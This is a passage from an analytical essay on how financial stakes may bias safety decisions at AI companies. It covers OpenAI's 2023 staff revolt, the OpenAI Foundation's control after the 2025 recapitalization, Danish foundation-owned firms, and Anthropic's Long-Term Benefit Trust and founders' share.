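It is also hard to tell from the letter why employees signed it. Money, anger at the board and concern for the mission were all reasons to sign, and more than 90 percent of employees did, so there are few non-signers to compare them with. Some may have signed because their colleagues had. Altman and Murati also discussed the letter by text message, and Altman asked whether it was time to send it to the board, so the company's leaders played some part in how the staff's protest reached the directors.

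A better test would compare employees with different amounts at stake. If people with large holdings signed the letter hours before recent hires with almost none, that would suggest money was a motive, although long-serving employees also had more time to become loyal to Altman. The best comparison would be with a company that paid its staff entirely in cash and fired a popular chief executive as clumsily. On current evidence, equity probably made the staff quicker to revolt, but they may have done so without it.

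### How staff can limit a disinterested board

Whatever the employees' motives were, the crisis exposed a weakness in nonprofit control. Directors without a financial stake can still depend on people who have one and who can leave.

Weiss uses a simple model to explain why even a board that cares only about the public may give way to such a threat. Suppose a startup's product would do society 5 units of good if released now, or 15 with an added safety feature. An investor threatens to kill the company by cutting off its funding unless it releases the product immediately. The board would prefer to add the feature, but it can now choose only between 5 units and nothing, so it releases the product.

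If the product would do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the board would let the company fail. Society would still lose the 5 units of good that the safer product would have done because of the threat. Only a board that puts safety above every other benefit would never give in, and Weiss thinks such a board would harm society in other ways.

OpenAI's directors arguably faced a harder choice than the one in the model, with 700 employees in place of the investor. If the directors had held out, the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control, and the board would have had very few people left to carry out its mission. A director with no money at stake could therefore have concluded that the mission required taking Altman back. If the employees' financial interests were behind their threat to leave, those interests would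 then have shaped the outcome without biasing the director's judgment.

A board also depends on staff for information. Weiss argues that outside directors, however well qualified, can rarely match the founders' knowledge of the technology. They may accept a biased account of the risks if they trust the founders, or block a safe product if they don't. Removing the directors' equity solves neither problem. OpenAI's board said that a lack of candor was already hindering its work.

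OpenAI survived two other staff departures that did not put its board in this position. In 2021 a group of employees left to found Anthropic, reportedly over concerns that OpenAI was drifting from its mission. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen) describes a later "superalignment defection," the departure of researchers who worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In November 2023, by contrast, almost everyone threatened to leave at once, and Microsoft had enough money and computing power to take them in.

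The board's formal authority was enough to reject Musk's bid in 2025, but Altman also opposed the bid, so the directors did not have to overrule the people running the company. A stronger test would be a board decision that cost both executives and staff a lot of money but that they still accepted. There is no well-known example at OpenAI between 2019 and 2025.

Employees have continued to pressure OpenAI's leaders. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe a more recent case. Staff pressure does not always have to favor growth. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Its name suggests concern about how fast AI is advancing, and many signatories presumably had equity that a slowdown could make less valuable.

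However, a petition puts much less pressure on a company than a threat to resign. OpenAI fired Korbak and colleagues, who were safety and alignment researchers there, and they write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The company could carry on without three researchers, but in 2023 it could not have replaced 700 people in a week.

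## The OpenAI Foundation as controlling owner since October 2025

After the crisis of 2023, OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control but later decided to keep it. In the recapitalization of October 2025, the nonprofit also became one of the company's largest shareholders. Its directors now oversee the company's safety, and the amount their charity can give away depends on the company's share price.

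### How nonprofit control survived

By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Two state attorneys general had the authority to challenge the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in that state. Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, and Bonta also investigated.

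In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general, whom *Not for Private Gain* had urged to block the plan. OpenAI later said the nonprofit would also receive a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion.

Jennings hired an outside financial adviser to analyze the deal, and Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, provided that OpenAI kept a list of commitments. The deal closed on October 28. OpenAI's leaders had been ready to give up nonprofit control, so that control seems to have survived largely because officials with no stake in the company could threaten to go to court.

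### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft owned about 27 percent, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also holds the 15-year warrant, which OpenAI says will give the Foundation more shares the further the share price ends up above the tenfold threshold.

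Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does but cannot appoint the company's directors. That power comes with Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. According to the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors. It can also remove them, although the memorandum does not call that power "sole". The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares, but the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

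The Foundation now controls the company less directly than before, when the nonprofit's board also governed the business. The company has its own board, and the Foundation acts mainly by choosing that board's members.

The nonprofit's board also lost its power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts will now verify any such claim, and Fortune reports that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 even if OpenAI reaches AGI. The board can therefore no longer cut off its largest outside investor by declaring AGI, but Microsoft also has less reason to pressure the board over that question.

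### What the attorneys general required

The most unusual condition, set out in the California Attorney General's memorandum, requires the company's board to consider only the mission when it decides safety or security questions. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, but on these questions they may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all. Because the Foundation is also a stockholder, the rule appears to forbid them from considering the Foundation's own wealth.

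The rule should help a director who wants to delay a launch but fears a shareholder lawsuit. It should also deter one who would knowingly put revenue first, at least if there is a written record of the discussion. But it can do little about sincere bias. A director who has come to believe that a worrying test result is an artifact can vote for the launch with only the mission in mind, and so obey the rule. Someone must also recognize that a decision concerns safety, and a release date can look like an ordinary business matter.

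A second group of conditions protects the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee can order changes or halt a release even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because employees with equity help write the thresholds and run the tests, and they may be too lenient.

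The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board. He can attend its meetings and must receive any safety information that its directors receive. However, this does not give him access to information that managers withhold from the directors.

The attorneys general also set a loose limit on overlap between the two boards. All of the Foundation's eight initial directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, which OpenAI said would "avoid fragmented governance." Delaware and California required only that, within a year, a second Foundation director not sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to put the mission ahead of private interests.

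Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they do not work for it and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides who qualifies, and the memorandum does not say whether owning shares would rule a director out. It also has no rule like the 2019 one that kept directors with a financial stake in the minority. Altman, who sits on both boards, owns no equity in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

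California's attorney general can meet some of the Foundation's directors twice a year and senior company staff every quarter to check that OpenAI keeps its promises. The state can hire experts to review major changes and bill the Foundation. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize *Not for Private Gain*, opposed the deal but called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings," according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), said the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but the board's defeat supports Weissman's doubts about how effective its legal powers are.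 Since the recapitalization, there has been no well-known case of the committee stopping a release that management wanted, though it may have obtained changes in private.

### The Foundation's first year

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The Foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in company equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The stake has almost certainly gained value since then.

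Its giving is still small by comparison. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved another $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, which would be around $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. But it is not legally a private foundation, so it can keep nearly all of its stock for a long time.

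The Foundation has committed $25 billion over the long term to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," or helping society withstand the risks of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved from the company to lead the resilience program. According to OpenAI, part of that program pays for independent testing of AI models and research on safety standards. This could improve judgments about risk across the industry, but some independent testers will get money from a charity that benefits when OpenAI's models do well.

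In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, its second director without a vote on the company's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI testing for the US government. The Foundation said he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI had originally said that a Foundation director would "transition" off the company's board, but it added someone new instead. That fits Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors not be on the company's board. Under California's memorandum, a "current" director will serve only on the Foundation's board, which may mean someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed it. If none of the earlier directors has left, seven of the Foundation's nine directors still sit on both boards.

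OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September he said the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. At $1.25 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion, though share sales since the recapitalization will have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

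### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have undone parts of this structure. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The suit also accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the case depended on when the alleged breach took place. OpenAI argued that Musk was too late, since his donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit business dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when he said a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI formally kept the caps until 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early over this question and left it to the jury, according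 to the Daily Journal.

In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They were only advising the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. The court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether nonprofit control works. It leaves the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce the mission. (Two of Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI over competition between chatbots. That trial is due in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), and does not concern the nonprofit.)

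### Is a charity that owns the company disinterested?

When the deal closed, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company." Taylor meant this as an advantage, since the money will pay for medical research and other good works, but it is also the main objection to relying on the Foundation as a check on financial bias. If a safety finding cut the company's value by 10 percent, the Foundation's equity would lose about $14 billion at the end-of-2025 valuation, more than half of the $25 billion it has promised to give.

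A Foundation director who owns no OpenAI shares has no personal financial stake in the company, but the Foundation does. How much this matters depends on whether an institution's financial interests bias people's judgment the way their own interests do.

There are good reasons to think they do so less. A director cannot spend the endowment on a house or leave it to their children. The Foundation could also lose $14 billion without having to cancel any grant it has made so far. And its mission covers everyone a dangerous model might hurt, so its directors are supposed to consider harms that ordinary shareholders can ignore.

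The nonprofit also had a financial interest in OpenAI's success before 2025, because it would have received whatever investors earned above their caps. The recapitalization changed when that interest takes effect. Suppose the old caps had let investors receive the first $100 billion OpenAI paid out, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The table compares this simplified version of the old terms with a plain 26 percent stake, leaving out the warrant.

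| Growth in total payouts | Nonprofit's gain under the caps | Nonprofit's gain with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion to $22 billion | $0 | $520 million |
| $200 billion to $220 billion | $20 billion | $5.2 billion |

Under the old terms, the nonprofit would gain nothing from ordinary growth but a great deal from extraordinary success. Now it gains from any growth, so its directors have more reason to worry about how a safety decision will affect this year's valuation and less reason to gamble on a huge payoff later. The warrant restores some of the old incentive because it depends on a tenfold rise in the share price. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalization, so such a rise would make it worth at least $5 trillion, assuming the number of shares does not fall. OpenAI would probably have to build extremely powerful systems to reach that value.

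One reason to doubt that the Foundation is disinterested is that its directors presumably care about its work. If delaying a model permanently reduced the company's value by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $7 billion. If it could save a life for every $5,000 it spent, that money could have saved 1.4 million people. A director who would never approve a risky launch for a personal bonus might find this hard to ignore. The director might even find it easier to accept a weak argument that the model is safe, because the motive would feel generous instead of greedy.

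Part of that reasoning could be legitimate, since a charity may reasonably compare the good its money would do with the harm a product might cause. The reasoning goes wrong when the lost money affects the director's estimate of the harm. This would not strictly be financial bias, since the director gains nothing, but the resulting judgment could be just as wrong. The experiment by Gneezy and colleagues did not measure this effect, because the advisers in it kept their commissions.

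The mission-only rule does not clearly solve the problem. It bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but a director could argue that curing diseases with the Foundation's money is part of the mission, not a financial interest. OpenAI encourages that view by writing that the new structure ensures "the company's mission and commercial success advance together." Directors who believe the two always advance together will rarely see a conflict between them.

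Critics of the deal have mostly complained that the nonprofit got too little. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that it gave up most of the company's potential profits and much of its control for a minority stake. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Mowshowitz thought a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares. This is a strong argument about who should benefit from AGI. But a stake twice as large would also have doubled the Foundation's losses when a safety finding lowered the company's value, which could have made it a less impartial overseer.

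The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares. Its power to appoint directors depends on its Class N shares rather than its 26 percent stake, so it could apparently sell much of its ordinary stock and still control the company. If it sold half, a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $7 billion instead of $14 billion. Inside Philanthropy calls the present endowment "a single, illiquid stake," but a stock market listing would make selling easier. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids the conflict because it helps choose directors without holding any economic stake.

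If the Foundation sold its OpenAI stock, it would miss any later gains, and a large sale by the controlling owner could alarm other investors. Directors who want the charity to have as much money as possible may therefore keep the stock, especially if they think OpenAI will keep growing. That belief could also make them too optimistic about its products, even if they have no money of their own at stake.

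### What Denmark's foundation-owned companies suggest

OpenAI's arrangement is rare in the United States, but charitable foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for generations. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still holds most of the votes in Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk through a holding company that has about 28 percent of the shares and 77 percent of the votes. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a company in which other investors own most of the equity.

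Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, examined foundation-owned companies in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). Earlier research had found that these companies performed about as well as those owned by ordinary investors, which was surprising because the people who run a foundation do not get richer when its company makes more money.

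Hansmann and Thomsen used data from 2003 to 2008 on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies to study why some were more successful than others. They focused on "managerial distance," a combined measure of how separate a foundation's leadership is from its company's. Distance is greater, for instance, when fewer people serve on both boards. Companies with more distance tended to perform better economically. They suggest that distance helps a foundation's directors act as "virtual owners," who judge the company's managers from outside instead of identifying with them.

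OpenAI ranks poorly by this measure, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and the company's chief executive sits on both boards. If distance helps directors see that a strategy is failing, it might also help them see that managers are playing down a risk. That would be a reason to have many more separate directors than the two the attorneys general required.

But the study measured economic performance, not safety. If directors with no personal stake can look after a company's profits about as well as investors do, removing personal stakes does not make people indifferent to profit. More distance might make OpenAI's Foundation better at questioning Altman about safety, or more demanding about growth. The correlation also doesn't prove that distance caused the better results. A foundation may leave a successful company alone and step in when a company is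 struggling.

The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk took such a step in October 2025. The company's share price had fallen sharply, and the foundation wanted faster and deeper changes to the board than the company's chair did. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair of the company's board. The foundation won its dispute, unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, but it wanted to improve the company's commercial prospects. A better precedent for OpenAI would be a foundation that knowingly gave up a large part of its endowment to protect the public.

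Danish foundations also rarely have to make the final judgment on whether a product is safe. Medicines regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk may sell a new drug. The attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's commitments, but they do not approve its models before release. A mistake by the Foundation's safety committee could therefore do more damage than a similar one by a drug company's owners.

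## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of the company it is supposed to oversee. Anthropic tried to avoid that problem by having the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, elect a majority of its directors. The trustees would not personally lose money if a safety finding halved Anthropic's value, so the main doubts about the trust concern how much power it has and who can overrule it.

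### How the trustees get their power

Anthropic included an early version of the trust in the documents for a 2021 funding round, then spent two years reworking the legal design. It launched the trust in 2023 with a new type of share, called Class T, which only the trust can hold. An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's value. Class T gives the trustees the right to elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, noted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Class T shares originally carried a very small financial claim. According to the prospectus for the stock market listing, they now have no economic rights.

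The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a goal rather than managing property for particular people, as most trustees do. They must use their powers to make sure Anthropic balances its investors' returns with its mission and the interests of people it affects. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough.

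Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). A trustee who values that income has some reason to stay on good terms with colleagues and the company, but the fee does not depend on the company's valuation.

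A trustee who owns no part of the company can still have a financial interest in its future. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Senior jobs at AI companies usually come with equity, so a trustee who hopes to be hired can gain from pleasing the company. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would remove most of the temptation for other trustees.

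Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the first group of trustees in 2023. That group also included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the heads of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees in October 2026 as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

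### A majority that lasted about a month

The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, from one of five to two and then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an untested design and thought a young company works better with fewer people involved in governing it.

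The trust gained a majority on Anthropic's board on April 14, 2026, more than a year early, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up most of the board, which meant four of its seven seats.

One of the four directors chosen by the trust, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced Kreps by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's charter. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Owning shares presumably would not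 count as a conflict, since that would disqualify him from almost every vote.

For more than four months, Dario Amodei could have decided whether to release a model if the trust's directors had all voted to delay it and the other directors had all voted to release it. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat sooner, so it reflects their pace more than the trust's design. The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, but an authorized seat can be empty. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" in 2026 to his own question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

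### What the trust cannot do

Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority to manage the company or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic had similarly said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It wanted the trustees to focus on rare events with consequences far beyond the company. For example, they could make sure that its leaders have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting a fast launch above everything else.

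If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could urge Anthropic's directors to hold it back, but they could not order the company to do so. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had chosen, and the new directors could then vote to stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. But finding new directors takes time, and the model might already be released by then. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

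The slower route may be deliberate. TIME reported that after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, people kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he always said no. Four OpenAI directors could remove the chief executive in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic's trustees would first have to persuade or replace directors. This helps protect the company from a hasty firing, but it also makes it harder for the trustees to remove a chief executive they have good reason to distrust.

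The trustees do have some less formal influence. They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg and Pau. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major steps, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, and the company can refuse only for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. They can also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai).

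The trust does not reduce what safety reviewers, or the executives who read their reports, stand to lose from an alarming finding. The directors it chooses may also have financial stakes, because the requirement to be financially disinterested applies to the trustees, not the directors.

The trust can reduce financial bias mainly by changing whom the directors want to please. Directors elected by the trust answer to people who don't gain when the share price rises, so they may find it easier than directors elected by investors to take an alarming test result seriously. Anthropic had this in mind when it called the trust "a different kind of stockholder." The effect is plausible, but it depends on the trustees being willing to remove a director who puts growth first, and they have no well-known record of doing so.

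### The founders' share

Before its listing in November 2026, Anthropic divided votes and money among five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
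| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share that decides most questions put to a stockholder vote, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute it by selling more stock. Any four of the seven founders can direct its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, an early colleague who is often called a co-founder, has no part in it.

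If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders, so ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70 percent in favor. The founders' 50.1 percent then splits 70 to 30, and the proposal passes.

The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. To stay a member, a founder needs to keep only a small part of the Anthropic stock they own now.

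The founders own a much smaller share of the company than of its votes. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of Anthropic, so together the founders own roughly 10 percent.

Anthropic justified the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters report. The share does protect the founders from one kind of pressure, because public investors who wanted faster releases could not vote them off the board or force a sale of the company. The founders would keep control even if they delayed a model and the share price fell.

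It would still cost them a great deal of money, because the special share does not protect the value of their ordinary stock. Founders who are safe from shareholders also seem to stay interested in returns. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that went public after 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may be because investors accept weaker voting rights in the companies they most want to own, but nothing in the figures suggests that secure founders neglect profit.

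### Who can overrule the trust

Trustees who choose their own successors could do a lot of damage if nobody could correct them. They might pick incompetent directors, fight among themselves, or come to serve their own cause. In the original design, most changes to the trust needed the trustees' agreement, but as a "failsafe," a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without it. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

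AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinizes AI companies, argued that this could leave the trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the required percentages, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough shares to reach them. Even without a stockholder vote, trustees might avoid unwelcome decisions for fear of losing their powers. An investor could also try to buy enough shares to reach the threshold, remove the trust and profit from the resulting rise in the share price.

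The blog also argued that Anthropic could easily publish a few percentages, so it was probably withholding them because they looked bad. This seems too strong, since companies keep agreements with investors private for many reasons. But Anthropic was asking the public to rely on the trust, and outsiders could not check how easily stockholders could remove it. The agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, according to loops, who found no override in the company's charter and concluded that the override must be in the trust's own documents.

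Anthropic defended the failsafe by calling the trust "an experiment" and saying that few people get something like this right the first time. Morley and colleagues added that a supermajority vote protects stockholders from the trustees. The argument for some form of correction is strong. AI Lab Watch accepted that another group might need power over the trust, and OpenAI's crisis showed how much trouble a disinterested board can cause when it acts in haste. However, correction doesn't have to come from owners. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general with no stake in the company can enforce the nonprofit's commitments.

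In a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June 2026, corporate governance scholars judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. They did not think Anthropic had resolved the tension between mission and profit, and they pointed to the investors' power to end the trust by supermajority.

The listing changed whose votes matter in overriding the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes of the founders that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust, which suggests that neither group can do so alone. The founders would act through Class F and the staff through Class E. The prospectus gives Class E a vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI summarizes as "specified protections." An earlier Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described Class E as a tie-breaker on some corporate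 issues.

That story gave no figure for how many employees would have to agree, and the strength of the check depends heavily on that number. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had one vote, the founders would need about 2,650 of them under a simple majority rule and about 4,240 under an 80 percent rule. If votes were instead weighted by holdings, early hires with the most money at stake would have the most say.

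The old failsafe depended on a large majority of stockholders, many of them outside investors. Those investors probably can no longer remove the trust on their own. Even if the old rule still applies, Class A holders have at most 49.9 percent of general votes. As long as the founders' votes count, any supermajority would need them, and buying more stock would not change that.

This makes the trust safer from Wall Street, but the employees who could override it also have a financial stake in its decisions. At the listing price, a decision by the trust that cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent would cost the staff about $23 billion. Amazon and Google could absorb a similar percentage loss on their Anthropic shares much more easily than an employee whose savings are almost entirely in the company. If financial bias grows with the share of a person's wealth at risk, employees may be more biased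 judges of the trust than the investors they replaced.

At OpenAI, staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees may be able to help reverse one by voting, which would be much easier for them. They could also withhold their votes if the founders wanted to overrule the trustees on a safety question, and many of them took jobs at Anthropic because they worried about AI. It is unclear whether those worries would outweigh several million dollars, and the same uncertainty makes their safety judgments hard to assess.

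Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over when they leave. The founders' share can lapse, while the trust's Class T stock has no expiration date. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The current membership supports this, since all four trustees built their careers outside AI research. They may be excellent at spotting an evasive executive or a weak board, but in a technical dispute about whether a test result is real or an artifact, they would have to rely heavily on experts, most of whom work for the company and own part of it.

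Other scholars have focused on the company's legal freedom to put its mission first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, he said, but directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly."

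### The decision to drop the pause commitments

Anthropic had already faced a version of that question nine months before its listing. It had promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do, whether or not its competitors also paused. On February 24, 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause alone.

Anthropic holds that a pause by a single company does little good if its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus, under which Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. This fits a belief the company has held for years. Morley and colleagues wrote that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and business. If that is right, a company that stops alone loses the revenue that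 pays for its safety research and much of its influence over others, while its rivals still build the dangerous models.

The trust does not seem to have played a visible part. In February it had chosen at most half of the directors, and it gained a majority only when Narasimhan was appointed seven weeks later. The trustees could have advised against the change, but there is no well-known public objection from them, and no sign that they tried to restore the commitment once they had a majority. They may have agreed with the decision, or they may have disagreed but thought it was outside their role or doubted that they would win.

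Anthropic's leaders had a strong financial reason to find the argument for dropping the commitment convincing. The company arranged a share sale that month at a valuation of $350 billion. If each founder still owned about 1.4 percent, as in October, each stake was worth about $5 billion. A pause that cut the company's value by 10 percent would have cost each founder roughly $500 million on paper. It is also very hard to know how much a pause would help. Gneezy and colleagues found that advisers kept giving biased advice when they had even a weak justification for it, and the justification for dropping the commitment was fairly strong.

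But the same decision could have come from an honest change of mind. A pause does more good when a company is far ahead, because nobody else can immediately build what it declines to build. As competitors catch up, a pause does less good but still sets the company back. People with no shares in any AI company can accept this reasoning. The founders also already believed that safety depended on commercial success back when their shares were worth far less, so their present wealth cannot fully explain that belief.

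The timing doesn't show whether competition or financial interest led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. Competition and the value of the founders' shares both grew enormously after the company made the commitment, and either could have made a pause look less sensible. It would help to know whether Anthropic had said in advance how much competition would justify dropping the commitment. A threshold written down in 2023, when less money was at stake, would have been harder to adjust later to suit the company.

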